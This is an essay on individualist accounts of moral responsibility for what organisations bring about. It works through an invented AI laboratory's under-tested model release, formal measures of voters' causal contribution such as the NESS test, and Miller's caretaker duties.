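# Individual responsibility for what organisations bring about, without treating organisations as agents

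## The question, the kinds of responsibility and an example laboratory

Philosophers who write about collective responsibility ask who is responsible for what groups of people bring about. Much of their debate concerns whether a company or a state can itself be to blame, in the way a person can. Even if only people can be to blame, there is a narrower question of which people, if any, are responsible for a result that none of them chose. An *individualist account* tries to answer this question by placing all moral responsibility on individual people, singly or together, and none on the organisation they belong to.

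The question is hard when a great many people contribute to something bad that none of them produced alone or set out to produce. Such a result is an *aggregate outcome*. *Collective Responsibility Gaps* (Collins 2018) uses the example of the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a stretch of ocean perhaps twice the size of the continental United States and full of small floating bits of plastic. Drinks companies sold the bottles, shoppers dropped them, and local governments put no bins on the beach. Nobody can trace a fragment to a particular shopper, or even to a particular factory. Each contributor also has an excuse that isn't a bad one when taken on its own. A drinks company, for example, can say that a competitor's bottles would be floating there instead.

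### The problem of many hands

This trouble arises inside organisations, where the political theorist Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it becomes hard, even in principle, to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought that two common responses, blaming whoever is highest in the chain of command and blaming the body as a whole, both distort the notion of responsibility. He proposed to keep asking what each individual official caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

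Thompson returned to the problem after a run of disasters. In April 2010 an explosion on a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil into the sea. Four years later, according to *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson 2014), investigators and courts had not entirely settled which companies and which people were responsible. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) explains the problems with simple ways of assigning blame. If critics blame only the organisation, either every member is equally guilty or none is, whatever each of them did. If they blame individuals without much care, either people who could not have prevented the result are punished, or a leader announces that he takes responsibility and nothing further happens to him.

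Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart later defined the problem more tightly, in a book discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They say it arises when one can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not any individual. An individualist cannot use this definition as it stands, because it assumes that a collective can bear responsibility. Thompson's version assumes less, since it describes only a difficulty in finding the responsible individual and leaves open whether any other party is responsible.

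### An invented laboratory

The example laboratory is a fictional company that develops large AI models, and its figures are invented. Its newest model was the work of 200 engineers. A release committee of five people decides by simple majority when to release a model. When the committee considered this one, the company had yet to run a third of its planned safety tests. The committee voted 4 to 1 to release it anyway. Some time earlier, the safety team had asked for 15% of the company's research computing power, and the board had given safety work 5%. After the release, two rival companies shortened their own testing.

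Suppose also that nobody involved wanted a badly tested model or an industry that tests less than it used to. The engineers wanted their work to reach people. The four who voted yes thought the remaining tests were unlikely to reveal any problems, and other teams were asking the board for the same computers.

Two outcomes need explaining. *Under-investment in safety* means spending less on preventing harm than a stated standard requires. The standard in the example is the 15% that the safety team asked for, so safety work got a third of what it needed. (Readers who think the team asked for too much can use any other figure above 5%, and the questions stay the same.) *Acceleration* means that competitors shorten development and testing because each expects the others to do so. Whether the model later harms anyone is left open, but both outcomes are already bad because they expose people to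 dangers that fuller testing might have caught.

The under-investment happened inside a single company with a board, a committee and a voting rule. There was never a meeting where anyone could have voted for the acceleration.

### What "responsible" can mean

People mean at least four things by the word, and a good deal of argument about organisations comes from running them together.

*Causal responsibility* for an outcome belongs to whatever helped produce it. It carries no praise or blame and does not require an agent. In Collins's example, a storm is causally responsible for a fallen power line. The board's budget, the committee's vote, the engineers' work and the price of computer chips are all among the causes of the laboratory's release.

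*Blameworthiness* means being open to justified blame for something bad that has happened. When we call a person blameworthy, we judge her for what she has already done. Most philosophers who ask whether anyone is "morally responsible" for an organisation's failure have this kind of responsibility in mind.

*Liability* means having to pay or bear a penalty, and it can fall on people who did nothing wrong. Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, gives the example of a teacher who cannot find the culprits and so punishes the whole class. The law does something similar when it makes parents answer for their children or proceeds against a corporation as though it were one person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* adds the case of American warships where the entire crew loses its shore leave because several sailors misbehaved. Lewis accepted that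 societies sometimes need such measures, but he denied that they make the innocent guilty. He thought they show only that the available methods are crude.

An individualist can therefore accept that a court may fine the example laboratory. Thompson likewise says that the state can fine an organisation, and the public can condemn it, even if it is not a moral agent. But he also says that individuals end up paying the fine. In the laboratory's case, those individuals may have no connection with the vote.

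*Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to see to it that something gets done or changed. According to *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle*, such a responsibility falls on some people and not others, requires them to act, and aims to put a bad situation right. Being at fault is one reason it might fall on someone. Blomfield (2023), writing about climate change, also mentions having caused the problem and having benefited from it. Being able to help may be another reason, though Collins thinks that ability alone grounds a duty only where the good at stake is very large compared with what else the person could do.

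Blame and forward-looking duty often fall on the same person, because people usually earn blame by neglecting a duty they had. But a person can also have either one without the other. If one of the four who voted for release leaves the company the next week, she may be to blame for the vote, but she can no longer order the missing tests. Her replacement on the committee can order them, though he had no part in the release. Someone who asks only "who is responsible?" will get two names and may think that one of them must be a mistake.

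Van de Poel and his co-authors distinguish five kinds of responsibility, including accountability, which means having to answer for what happened. The four kinds above are enough for the laboratory example, and blameworthiness is the most difficult of them.

### When a person is to blame

On the standard view, which Thompson adopts, a person is responsible for an outcome if what she did or failed to do was a cause of it, and if she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. These conditions of contribution, knowledge and control are each harder to apply to a group.

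The usual test of contribution is whether the outcome would have happened without the person's act. If any one of the four committee members who voted yes had voted no, the motion would still have passed, 3 to 2. So none of the four was *pivotal*, meaning that none could have changed the outcome by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The release was *overdetermined*, because it had more votes than it needed. The usual test therefore implies that no member of the committee caused the release, which is absurd, given that the committee released the model by voting.

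Thompson repairs the test with an idea from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other act sufficient for the outcome been present. If any one of the four votes is set aside as surplus, each of the other three becomes necessary, so all four count as causes. This does not establish how much each voter contributed or that any of them is to blame, because causal contribution is only a threshold condition for responsibility.

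Whether we can name those responsible also depends on how we describe the outcome. Thompson observes that it may be impossible to name anyone who caused the environmental damage from the Gulf spill, but we may be able to name people who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, if the outcome in the laboratory example is that the industry now tests less, we can't name anyone in particular. If it is that the company released a model with a third of its tests not run, we can name the four people who raised their hands. But this narrower description leaves out most of what made the result alarming.

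For Thompson, an executive meets the knowledge requirement if she should have known that mistakes of the kind that occurred were probable, even if she did not foresee exactly which subordinate would cut which corner. When people have strong incentives to finish a job fast, any competent manager can expect safety to suffer. Ignorance that someone arranged for herself, or fell into through negligence, does not excuse her. The committee plainly knew about the missing tests, though some of the 200 engineers may not have. It is harder to say whether the committee should have foreseen the rivals' reaction, but it is not unusual to think that competitors may hurry if the laboratory does.

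Van de Poel and Sand note that people commonly assume nobody can be responsible for what is beyond her control, and add that different kinds of responsibility may require different kinds of control. In organisations the excuse is usually "I had no choice", which Thompson advises against taking literally. He compares officials who say this with Aristotle's sea captain, who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain does choose, though he likes neither option. Thompson says that regulators may have had to allow drilling in deep water, but that they had the authority to demand safety spending to match. Similarly, the committee may have faced real commercial pressure to release soon, but could still have released later. How much blame remains depends on how much control a person lacked.

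Competition makes the excuse stronger. Collins, drawing on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's work on sweatshops, points out that a firm with very thin margins may have to keep up a harmful practice to survive, so telling it to stop would be too demanding. She is less inclined to excuse firms that make huge profits. The strength of the example laboratory's excuse therefore depends a good deal on how long it could wait and still survive, which its directors would know but outsiders might not.

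Some philosophers want a stricter condition than any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) quotes Steven Sverdlik, who argued in 1987 that it is unfair to blame people for a result they did not intend to produce. If he is right, nobody at the laboratory can fairly be blamed for these results, since nobody intended safety work to fall short or rivals to hurry. But his condition seems too strict. Drivers who text at the wheel do not intend to hit anyone, yet most people blame them for the collision. Thompson's condition, that a person answers for what she should have expected, fits such cases better, and individualists who care about aggregate outcomes more or less have to adopt it.

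Thompson, who prefers to look for responsible individuals, grants that even after we give every official their due share of blame, the size of a disaster like the Gulf spill exceeds the sum of what the individuals did wrong. This depends on the idea that shares of blame should add up to the harm. Michael Zimmerman, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, denies that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. If several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a car, each can be fully to blame, and an extra pusher does not reduce the others' blame.

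### Organisations, industries and group agents

Collins sorts groups by what holds their members together. Those she calls agential groups have a procedure for turning reasons into decisions that belong to the group, as a board does when it votes. The example laboratory is an agential group. A diffuse group has no such procedure and no common goal, only members who resemble one another in some respect. "Tech companies" is one of her examples. Other groups fall in between, such as the lobbyists for an industry, who pursue the same goal and adjust to one another but have no way of making decisions as a group. The laboratory and its two rivals also adjust closely to one another, but they pursue opposed goals, so as competitors they are a diffuse group.

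A procedure lets a group make a decision that is more than a collection of its members' separate decisions. Collins imagines a corporate board that has to comment on the garbage patch. Half its members want to call it regrettable and half want to call it deplorable. They settle on "awful", which no member would have chosen on her own. Competitors cannot do this, so "The industry decided to test less" can only mean that one company after another decided to.

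A diffuse group can still cause things. Collins borrows an argument from the philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies about a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. When the pigeon pecks at a crimson target, the particular shade makes no difference, because it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. What makes the difference is that the target is red. Collins argues that, likewise, it makes no difference to the garbage patch whether any particular company used plastic, only that some large collection of companies and people did. So plastic users caused the patch as a group, though no single user caused it.

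Individualists can accept that plastic-users as a whole caused the patch, because causing something does not by itself make a group blameworthy. Collins agrees with them that a diffuse group can neither be blameworthy nor have duties, since it has no will of its own. But her claim that no single member caused the patch should worry them. If she is right, no member meets the condition of contribution, so no one can be blamed. An individualist who relies on causation therefore needs a broader idea of a cause than Collins's, such as the repaired test that Thompson applies to overdetermined outcomes.

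Many philosophers go further and hold that an organisation can be a *group agent*, with beliefs, aims and duties of its own, over and above those of its members. The organisation's decision procedure makes this conceivable, because it produces decisions, keeps them roughly consistent with one another, and continues while members come and go. Collins adds that such an organisation is a moral agent if members can put moral reasons to it through the procedure and it can respond to those reasons. On this view the laboratory itself, as distinct from its board, its committee and its engineers, might be to blame for the missing tests. Some defenders of group agency fear that without it, part of the blame for what organisations do would fall on no one.

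Lewis rejected collective responsibility, calling it a "barbarous notion". He wrote that the principle that nobody can be responsible for what another person does was about as certain as any in ethics. If people literally shared guilt, he argued, blame would fall on good and bad alike, and there would be no point in distinguishing better conduct from worse. The argument works well against spreading guilt among members, but has less force against blaming the organisation alone for its own conduct. To rule that out, one has to deny that an organisation can bear responsibility at all, as Narveson (2002) does in *Collective Responsibility*. He writes that individuals bear responsibility "because that is all there are". He allows that belonging to a group affects how people act, and would give each person a share of responsibility in proportion to her contribution. The business ethicist Manuel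 Velasquez came to a similar view of corporations by thinking about action. He argued that a person is responsible for what she intends and carries out with her own body, and that a corporation can act only through its members' bodies.

Defenders of group agents reply that people blame and resent organisations all the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cooper argued in 1968 that we cannot simply translate this blame into blame of particular members, because an organisation can outlast any given set of them. He conceded that blaming organisations might be a mistake. An individualist account does not have to settle this dispute. It succeeds if it can trace the laboratory's under-investment, or the industry's acceleration, to people who are responsible for it, and their responsibility would then be the same whether or not the laboratory is also an agent.

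### The individualist accounts

Five accounts try to explain individual responsibility for what organisations bring about without treating organisations as agents. In the simplest, each person is responsible for what her own acts and omissions causally contributed. According to the second, anyone who accepts a position also accepts its duties and is to blame for neglecting them. Christopher Kutz bases responsibility on *participatory intention*, the intention to do one's part in something that a group does together, which a person can have even if her part made no difference. Other philosophers argue that members of groups with no decision procedure can share blame, for instance because they could have organised themselves to prevent a harm and did not. The last account concerns who now has a duty to change the process that produced the result, rather than who is to blame for that result.

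Supporters of these accounts disagree about how much the accounts can cover together, and whether they leave a *responsibility gap*, a bad outcome that seems to call for blame although no individual meets the conditions for it. They also disagree about excuses. An engineer at the laboratory may say that someone else would have done the work if she had declined it. Another may say that he never knew about the missing tests, and the committee member who voted no may think that her vote clears her of responsibility.

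## Responsibility for one's own causal contribution

On the simplest individualist account, each person is responsible for her own causal contribution. To apply it, we have to trace a result back to particular people and then ask whether each of them acted freely and could reasonably have done something else. The release committee's vote at the example laboratory is small enough to work through in full.

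### Who caused the release

Four members, A, B, C and D, voted yes, and E voted no. On the simple test of causation, a member's vote caused the release only if the release would not have happened without it. None of the four yes votes meets this test, because the motion had one more than it needed. If D had voted no, the motion would have passed 3 to 2, and A, B and C would all have been causes. D's extra yes vote therefore clears the other three as well as D, so a committee worried about blame would only need to arrange a spare vote.

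The same thing happens when the outcome is good. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, imagine three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Two people could lift it, but all three do. The simple test implies that none of them caused the rescue.

Thompson's repair relies on the idea that surplus contributions can be set aside. Most writers now use the legal scholar Richard Wright's version of this idea, which he called the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause of an outcome if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for that outcome. To apply the test, we look for a set of actual conditions that includes the act and was enough to produce the outcome, then check whether the set would still have been enough without the act.

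Any three yes votes are enough for a release. The four actual yes votes contain four such trios: ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. Without A, the trio ABC has only two votes, which are not enough. A's vote was therefore necessary for that trio to be sufficient, so A is a cause. D's vote would have made up for the loss of A's, but this doesn't matter because D does not belong to that trio. B, C and D are causes for the same reason.

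E is not a cause, because any set of votes that is enough for a release is still enough without her no vote. Imagining a trio ABE in which she votes yes does not make her a cause either, because the test counts only what actually happened. *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility* (Felsenthal and Machover 2008) illustrates this restriction with a poisoner who poisons Giovanni's mushrooms but fails to poison his wine. He eats, drinks and dies. Poisoned wine would also have killed him, but that does not make drinking this wine a cause of his death.

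Whether someone is a cause can depend on the order of events. In one of Wright's examples, seven people each release a unit of pollution, and five units are enough to injure someone. All seven people are causes if the units arrive together, but if five units arrive first and cause the injury, the people who released the other two are not. D might therefore argue, if the committee voted one by one and D spoke last, that the others had already decided the outcome. Nick (2021), in *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?*, considers this argument for elections. She follows the philosopher Alvin Goldman in treating votes as simultaneous, since officials normally declare a winner only after counting them all. The same applies to a show of hands. Nick adds that even where late votes do come too late to contribute, we can still blame the voter for taking a risk, because she could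 not have been certain of this. This is less convincing in a room of five people, where the last to speak has heard everyone else.

### How much each voter contributed

The NESS test identifies causes but does not measure how large a contribution was. Many people feel that someone who votes with a bare majority has more to do with the result than someone who joins a unanimous vote. To quantify this difference, Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person pivotal. Anyone who is not a cause has a degree of 0.

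In a 3 to 2 vote, each yes-voter is pivotal, so k is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1. In the committee's actual vote of 4 to 1, one other yes-voter would have to switch before A became pivotal, so k is 1 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Had the vote been 5 to 0, two others would have had to switch, and each member's degree would be 1/3. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

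Braham and van Hees measure each person's share of the causation instead. They count the sufficient sets of actual votes in which a person's vote is necessary, then divide that count by the total of everyone's counts. A's vote is necessary in ABC, ABD and ACD, but not in ABCD, which would still have three votes without it. A's count is therefore 3, the four yes-voters' counts total 12, and A's share is 3/12, or 1/4. (If we also form sets that include E's no vote, every count doubles and the shares stay the same.) Each yes-voter's share would be 1/3 in a 3 to 2 vote and 1/5 in a 5 to 0 vote.

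When votes are equal, this amounts to dividing 1 by the number of yes-voters. The method is more useful when some people have more power than others. Suppose the laboratory's chief executive could approve a release alone, any three of the other four members could approve it without her, and all five vote yes. On Braham and van Hees's figures for a committee with this structure, her share would be 11/23 and each other member's would be 3/23.

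Felsenthal and Machover object that a voter's share of the causation does not show whether she could have stopped the motion. If three people all vote yes, each has a share of 1/3 whether the rule is simple majority or unanimity, although under unanimity any one of them could have blocked it. A voter's share can even fall when she casts more votes for the motion. In one of their examples, a motion needs 11 votes and the largest voter has 6. When she buys a seventh from another voter and everyone again votes in favour, her share falls from 11/23 to 17/36.

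They prefer an absolute measure. They take all the sets of actual yes votes that would have carried the motion and calculate the proportion in which a given voter was necessary. The 4 to 1 vote has five such sets, the four trios and the full set of four. A is necessary in the three trios that include A, so A's figure is 3/5.

| Vote | Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | Share of causation (Braham and van Hees) | Absolute contribution (Felsenthal and Machover) |
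|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/5 |
| 5 to 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 3/8 |

Each figure in the table is for a single yes-voter. Anyone who voted no gets 0 on all three measures.

These numbers are less objective than they look, because they depend on which alternatives we consider. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a person with one vote and a person with 1,000 votes are both on the winning side. If the larger holder could have split her votes evenly, the single vote could have been decisive, and the person who cast it has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If she had to cast all 1,000 as a block, the single vote could never have mattered, and the degree is 0.

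Neither Chockler and Halpern nor Braham and van Hees think they have measured blame. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, which leaves out people's intentions and what else they could have done.

### What else responsibility requires

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, propose that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she chose autonomously, her conduct was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. On their account, to choose autonomously a person need only be able to weigh her options and choose among them consistently.

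The third condition is the most original part of their theory. For "otherwise", Braham and van Hees require only an alternative that would have been less likely to make the person a cause of the outcome. If the alternative had to prevent the outcome, all four yes-voters would be excused. Braham and van Hees imagine two snipers who fire at the same victim at the same moment. The first could not have saved the victim, since the second was determined to shoot whatever happened. But the first could have held his fire and had no part in the killing, and Braham and van Hees think this is enough to make him responsible.

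They make the comparison exact by counting. The *avoidance potential* of a choice is the number of situations in which someone who makes it does not become a cause of the outcome. They count only situations that could arise if the other people acted rationally on their own preferences. Suppose that all 16 ways the other four committee members can vote are realistic possibilities. If A votes yes, A is a cause of the release whenever at least two of the others also vote yes. This happens in 11 of the 16 cases, so a yes vote has an avoidance potential of 5. If A votes no, A never helps to cause the release, so a no vote has an avoidance potential of 16. A voted yes even though voting no was the better option.

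The option also has to be reasonable. If a carjacker threatens to kill a driver and then uses the car in a bank robbery, the driver has contributed to the robbery and could have refused to hand over the keys, but nobody could fairly expect him to refuse. A committee member has a weak excuse for not voting no if doing so would only annoy some colleagues, and a better one if she would lose her job. Braham and van Hees leave the question of how much a person has to be willing to lose to a separate moral theory.

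So A, B, C and D are each responsible for the release, and E is not. This conclusion depends on where we draw the boundaries of the case. Braham and van Hees point out that if we include the earlier decision to join the committee, even a dissenter might be responsible, because the vote might not have taken place without her. They think we have to justify the boundaries by what we want to know. (Whether some voting procedures leave every member with an excuse is a separate dispute.)

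The same reasoning applies to outcomes that nobody voted on. Braham and van Hees take the case of farmers who share a pasture. Each farmer does better by grazing more animals, whatever the others do, and together they ruin the land. Under the NESS test, a farmer is a cause of the ruin if they belong to a group whose grazing would have been just enough to bring it about. That farmer is responsible if they could reasonably have held back and would then not have been a cause. If every farmer meets both conditions, all of them are responsible, even though none could have saved the pasture alone.

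This result would be very useful for assigning responsibility for acceleration, because competing companies resemble the farmers in many ways. But the argument depends on the assumption that a farmer who holds back to a reasonable extent stops being a cause altogether, which is doubtful when people can hold back only a little. In an example from Braham and van Hees's work on degrees of causation, one litre of a toxin is enough to kill all the fish in a river. One firm pours in two litres and another pours in half a litre, and the second firm still has a fifth of the causation. Similarly, a company that cuts its testing by a quarter when its rivals cut theirs by half may still be contributing to an industry that tests too little. To be sure of contributing nothing, it might have to keep its testing at full length, and it would be harder to argue that this was a reasonable alternative.

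### The overfishing case

Another way to judge individuals starts from how much difference they could have expected to make. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what a person did with each thing she could have done instead. For each alternative, they calculate how much more probable her act made the bad outcome, and reduce that figure if the alternative would have been a greater burden to her. Her degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure across the alternatives. They normally use the person's own probabilities, but if she was careless about finding out the facts, they use the probabilities she should have had.

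They apply this to a group of fishermen. If more than a couple of them fail to limit their catch, the fish stocks will collapse and nobody will be allowed to fish the following year. All of them fish without limit, and the stocks collapse. Each fisherman is part of the cause. But if he had good reason to think that hardly anyone else would hold back, he could expect that his own restraint would almost certainly not save the fish. His blameworthiness is therefore low, and it usually falls as the number of fishermen grows.

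Together, the fishermen could have saved the stocks by agreeing to limit their catch. If we treat the group as a single agent, its degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it "somewhat disconcerting" that each of N fishermen may have much less than 1/N of the blame, since most people would give each of them 1/N if they all caught about the same amount. They suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measures might help divide the group's blame among its members, but leave the question open.

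An individualist cannot simply adopt the group's figure, because there was no single agent it could apply to. The figure describes what the fishermen could have done if they had agreed, which differs from what any of them could have done alone.

The mismatch can be large, as the committee example shows. Suppose A believed that each of the other four members had a 90% chance of voting yes, independently of the others. A's vote would decide the outcome only if exactly two of them voted yes, which had a chance of just under 5%. So if voting no would have been no more burdensome for A than voting yes, A's blameworthiness on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is about 0.05. If B, C and D had similar beliefs, the four yes-voters' blameworthiness adds up to about 0.2, although they could certainly have stopped the release by voting no together.

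Chockler and Halpern have their own *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected to have before she acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that one rifle holds live bullets but not which one. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thought all ten rifles equally likely to hold the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. With the beliefs described above, A's degree of blame on this definition is about 0.41, roughly eight times the other figure.

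The smaller number measures how much good A could have expected to do by voting no. That is relevant to how much a person should give up, since it would be hard to demand a year's income from a fisherman for one chance in a thousand of saving the fish. But it measures blame poorly. It implies that a committee member whose colleagues are all reckless deserves almost no blame for joining them, and that if all five members are reckless and know it, each of them deserves almost none.

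Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects to tests of responsibility based only on whether an act raises the probability of the outcome. He describes a firing squad in which each marksman knows that the prisoner will die whether or not he fires. None of them raises the probability of death, so such a test would make nobody responsible. Beckers also rejects Braham and van Hees's approach, which considers only the probability that the act will be a cause. In his example, a man turns on a switch that makes a bomb certain to explode, but because of the wiring, turning it on lowers the chance that his own act will count as a cause of the explosion. He is plainly responsible if his act does turn out to be a cause.

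Beckers therefore combines the two ideas. Our first concern should be to make the bad outcome less likely. But we are also responsible if we could have made it less likely that we cause the outcome, without making the outcome itself more likely, and did not. A could have avoided contributing to a release by voting no, without raising the chance of one, so A is responsible, however sure A was of the result. This seems the most plausible of the three positions, since it gives a person credit for trying to prevent a harm but does not excuse her for joining in one she expected anyway.

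### Does a larger majority mean less blame?

The figures in every column of the table fall as the majority grows. If E had changed her mind and voted yes, the degree of responsibility of each of the other four would have dropped from 1/2 to 1/3. The total also drops, from 3 for the three yes-voters in a 3 to 2 vote, to 2 for the four in a 4 to 1 vote, and to 5/3 for all five in a unanimous vote. If these figures measured blame, the total blame would shrink as more people agreed to release a badly tested model, and a committee member worried about blame would have a good reason to persuade the last dissenter to vote yes.

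The easiest reply is that these degrees of responsibility are not amounts of blame. Chockler and Halpern mention a principle of American injury law that a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury, and Zimmerman takes much the same view of the people who push the boulder. Their measure also has the opposite problem. It assigns a degree of responsibility of 1 both to a person who casts the only vote in a 1 to 0 decision and to a person who votes with the majority in a 100 to 99 decision, although the second can fairly protest that 99 others voted the same way.

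A measure can ignore the size of the majority. Felsenthal and Machover consider a version of their measure that covers every way the whole committee could have voted, including those in which members who actually voted no vote yes instead. In a committee of five, each yes-voter gets 3/8 whatever the margin. But this version doesn't reflect that in a 3 to 2 vote, any one of the yes-voters could have stopped the release.

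Nick makes the more practical point that surplus votes have effects of their own. A politician who wins by a landslide can claim a stronger mandate than one who barely wins, so a voter who adds to the margin may be to blame for emboldening him. Similarly, the safety team would find it harder to reopen a decision that all five committee members supported than one that passed by a single vote.

The margin therefore shows how much power each voter had to prevent the release. That power is relevant to what a voter could have achieved, but it isn't a good reason to reduce her blame. Braham and van Hees's three conditions avoid the problem because they determine only whether people are responsible, not how responsible they are.

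### Engineers and the vote

Most people at the laboratory were not on the committee. The 200 engineers built the model, but their work led to a release only because other people then voted for it. Beckers argues that Braham and van Hees's version of the NESS test cannot deal with indirect causes of this kind, because it treats everyone's choices as leading directly to the outcome. He imagines two assassins who both shoot at a victim. The first bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the second bullet misses. Only the first assassin caused the death, but a description that contains only the two decisions to shoot does not distinguish him from the second.

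The natural remedy is to apply the NESS test to each link in a chain of events. The engineer's work was a cause of the finished model, and the finished model was a cause of the release. But Beckers shows that this method counts too many things as causes. Suppose the first assassin does not shoot, so the victim stays on his feet and the second assassin's bullet kills him. Each link passes the test, so the first assassin's decision not to shoot counts as a cause of the death. This is absurd, since shooting would have killed the victim too. Beckers therefore also requires that the person had an alternative that would not have led to the same outcome by the same route, or by part of it. The assassin's decision not to shoot fails this requirement. An engineer's work will often meet it, at least if we ignore whether a colleague would have done the work instead.

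Once engineers count as causes, the measures give strange results. Suppose building the model took the work of all 200 engineers. Any one of them could have prevented the release by not doing her part, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, while each of the four people who voted for the release has only 1/2. Braham and van Hees's method gives each engineer a share of 5/1,012 and each yes-voter a share of 3/1,012, so the engineers together have almost 99% of the causation. If the work of any 150 engineers would have been enough, an engineer's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/51. Probably nobody at the laboratory knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and neither has anything to do with the missing safety tests.

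The engineers built the model so that the company could release it, which weakens the argument that the committee's decision broke the chain and so excludes them. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case from Hart and Honoré in which one man drops a lighted cigarette near a forest and, just as the fire is about to go out, another man deliberately pours oil on it. Hart and Honoré held that only the second man caused the forest fire. The first man's case differs from the engineers' because he did not start the fire so that someone else could feed it.

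Braham and van Hees's other two conditions help only a little. They assume that everyone knows which combinations of choices lead to which outcomes, but some of the engineers may not have known that any tests were missing. An engineer who did know could have refused to work on the model, but whether it was reasonable to ask this of her depends on what she would have lost by refusing and what her job required.

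Braham and van Hees themselves describe a case in which two people contribute equally to an outcome but do not deserve equal blame. A junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner of war, while a senior officer who could have overruled him stands by and says nothing. The order and the silence contribute equally to causing the execution, but the senior officer is more responsible because he had the authority to stop it. Unlike the engineers, the members of the release committee had that kind of authority over the release.

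## Duties that come with a position in the organisation

When we counted causal contributions, we assigned almost all of the causation of the release to the example laboratory's 200 engineers, who had no power to approve it. We can avoid this result by starting from people's positions. On this kind of account, a person who takes a job takes on its duties, and she is to blame for a bad outcome if she helped to cause it by neglecting them.

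### More power, more care

The legal scholar Erin Miller (2021) argues in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*) that people often owe others more care when they act as part of a group than when they act alone. On her view, someone is to blame for a bad outcome only if they contributed to it and showed too little *moral care*, the weight their decisions give to other people's interests. Care includes paying attention, so a healthy young bus passenger who stays seated while an elderly passenger struggles to stand may show too little care even if she never noticed, because a more caring person would have looked up.

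The care we owe others has a limit. Nobody blames a man for wearing a hat that blows off and hits a cyclist. But the limit is higher for people who are unusually dangerous to others or unusually able to help them. Someone with a deadly infectious disease has to take precautions that would be absurd for a healthy person. A dermatologist who sees a deadly skin growth on a stranger on the subway may be obliged to tell him, though someone without medical training who suspected the same thing might not be.

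Joining an organisation can make an ordinary person both more dangerous and more able to prevent harm. Suppose a car part has a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously. A driver who buys one can ignore the risk, but if a manufacturer buys a million, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will fail. (Miller also writes the chance as 0.000001%, but that is a hundred times smaller, and a million such parts would probably all work.)

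Mistakes are also easier to make in an organisation. Members follow rules written for other circumstances, and each may see only part of a decision. Miller concludes that a member has to investigate and reflect more than she would if she did something similar alone. She should also raise moral doubts with her colleagues and urge caution where it matters.

Some members can change the organisation's rules as well as act under them. Miller argues that they have *caretaker responsibility*, a duty to do as much as we can reasonably expect of someone in their position to make sure the organisation's rules and procedures lead it to act well. She compares them to parents, who must keep a child's behaviour within bounds until the child can do so alone, and to the owners of dangerous dogs. She thinks the producers of AI systems have similar duties when they design a system and decide whether to release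 it.

Miller's argument also covers people in charge of dangerous objects, such as a radioactive chemical in a laboratory, so it works even if an organisation is only a dangerous arrangement of people. An individualist who worries that comparing an organisation to a child treats it as a kind of agent can therefore still accept the argument.

Caretaker duties come from a person's knowledge and authority, not from membership alone. Miller thinks it is usually fair to impose them because people choose to take senior posts. Caretakers often have to act long before any harm occurs, which helps explain why it can seem that nobody did anything wrong. In one of her examples, a dozen pilots destroy a town because a typing error tripled each plane's intended bomb load. The officer who should have checked the order has fallen ill, fog hides the damage, and the enemy has jammed the radios. Miller thinks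 the pilots may be blameless. On her account, attention should turn to whoever let a bombing order depend on a single officer's check.

### The ignition switch

Miller's main example is an invented car company whose board is considering a cheaper ignition switch. Three engineers review it. One insists that the switch is unsafe, another thinks it is safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer insists that it is safe. Company policy requires them to vote on a common recommendation, and the senior engineer writes the only report. The design executive relies on this report when she tells the board that the switch is safe. The board defers to her, as company policy also requires, and votes 9 to 1 to use the switch.

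Research later predicts that the cars will be unusually popular, so the production executive proposes tripling production, and the board agrees. More employees come to doubt the switch, but their doubts never reach the board. Six drivers die before the company recalls the cars.

Everyone in this case has an excuse. The engineers voted only on whether the switch was safe, not on whether to build cars with it. The board had no access to the engineers' data. No one with all the facts ever decided to make that many cars with a risky switch.

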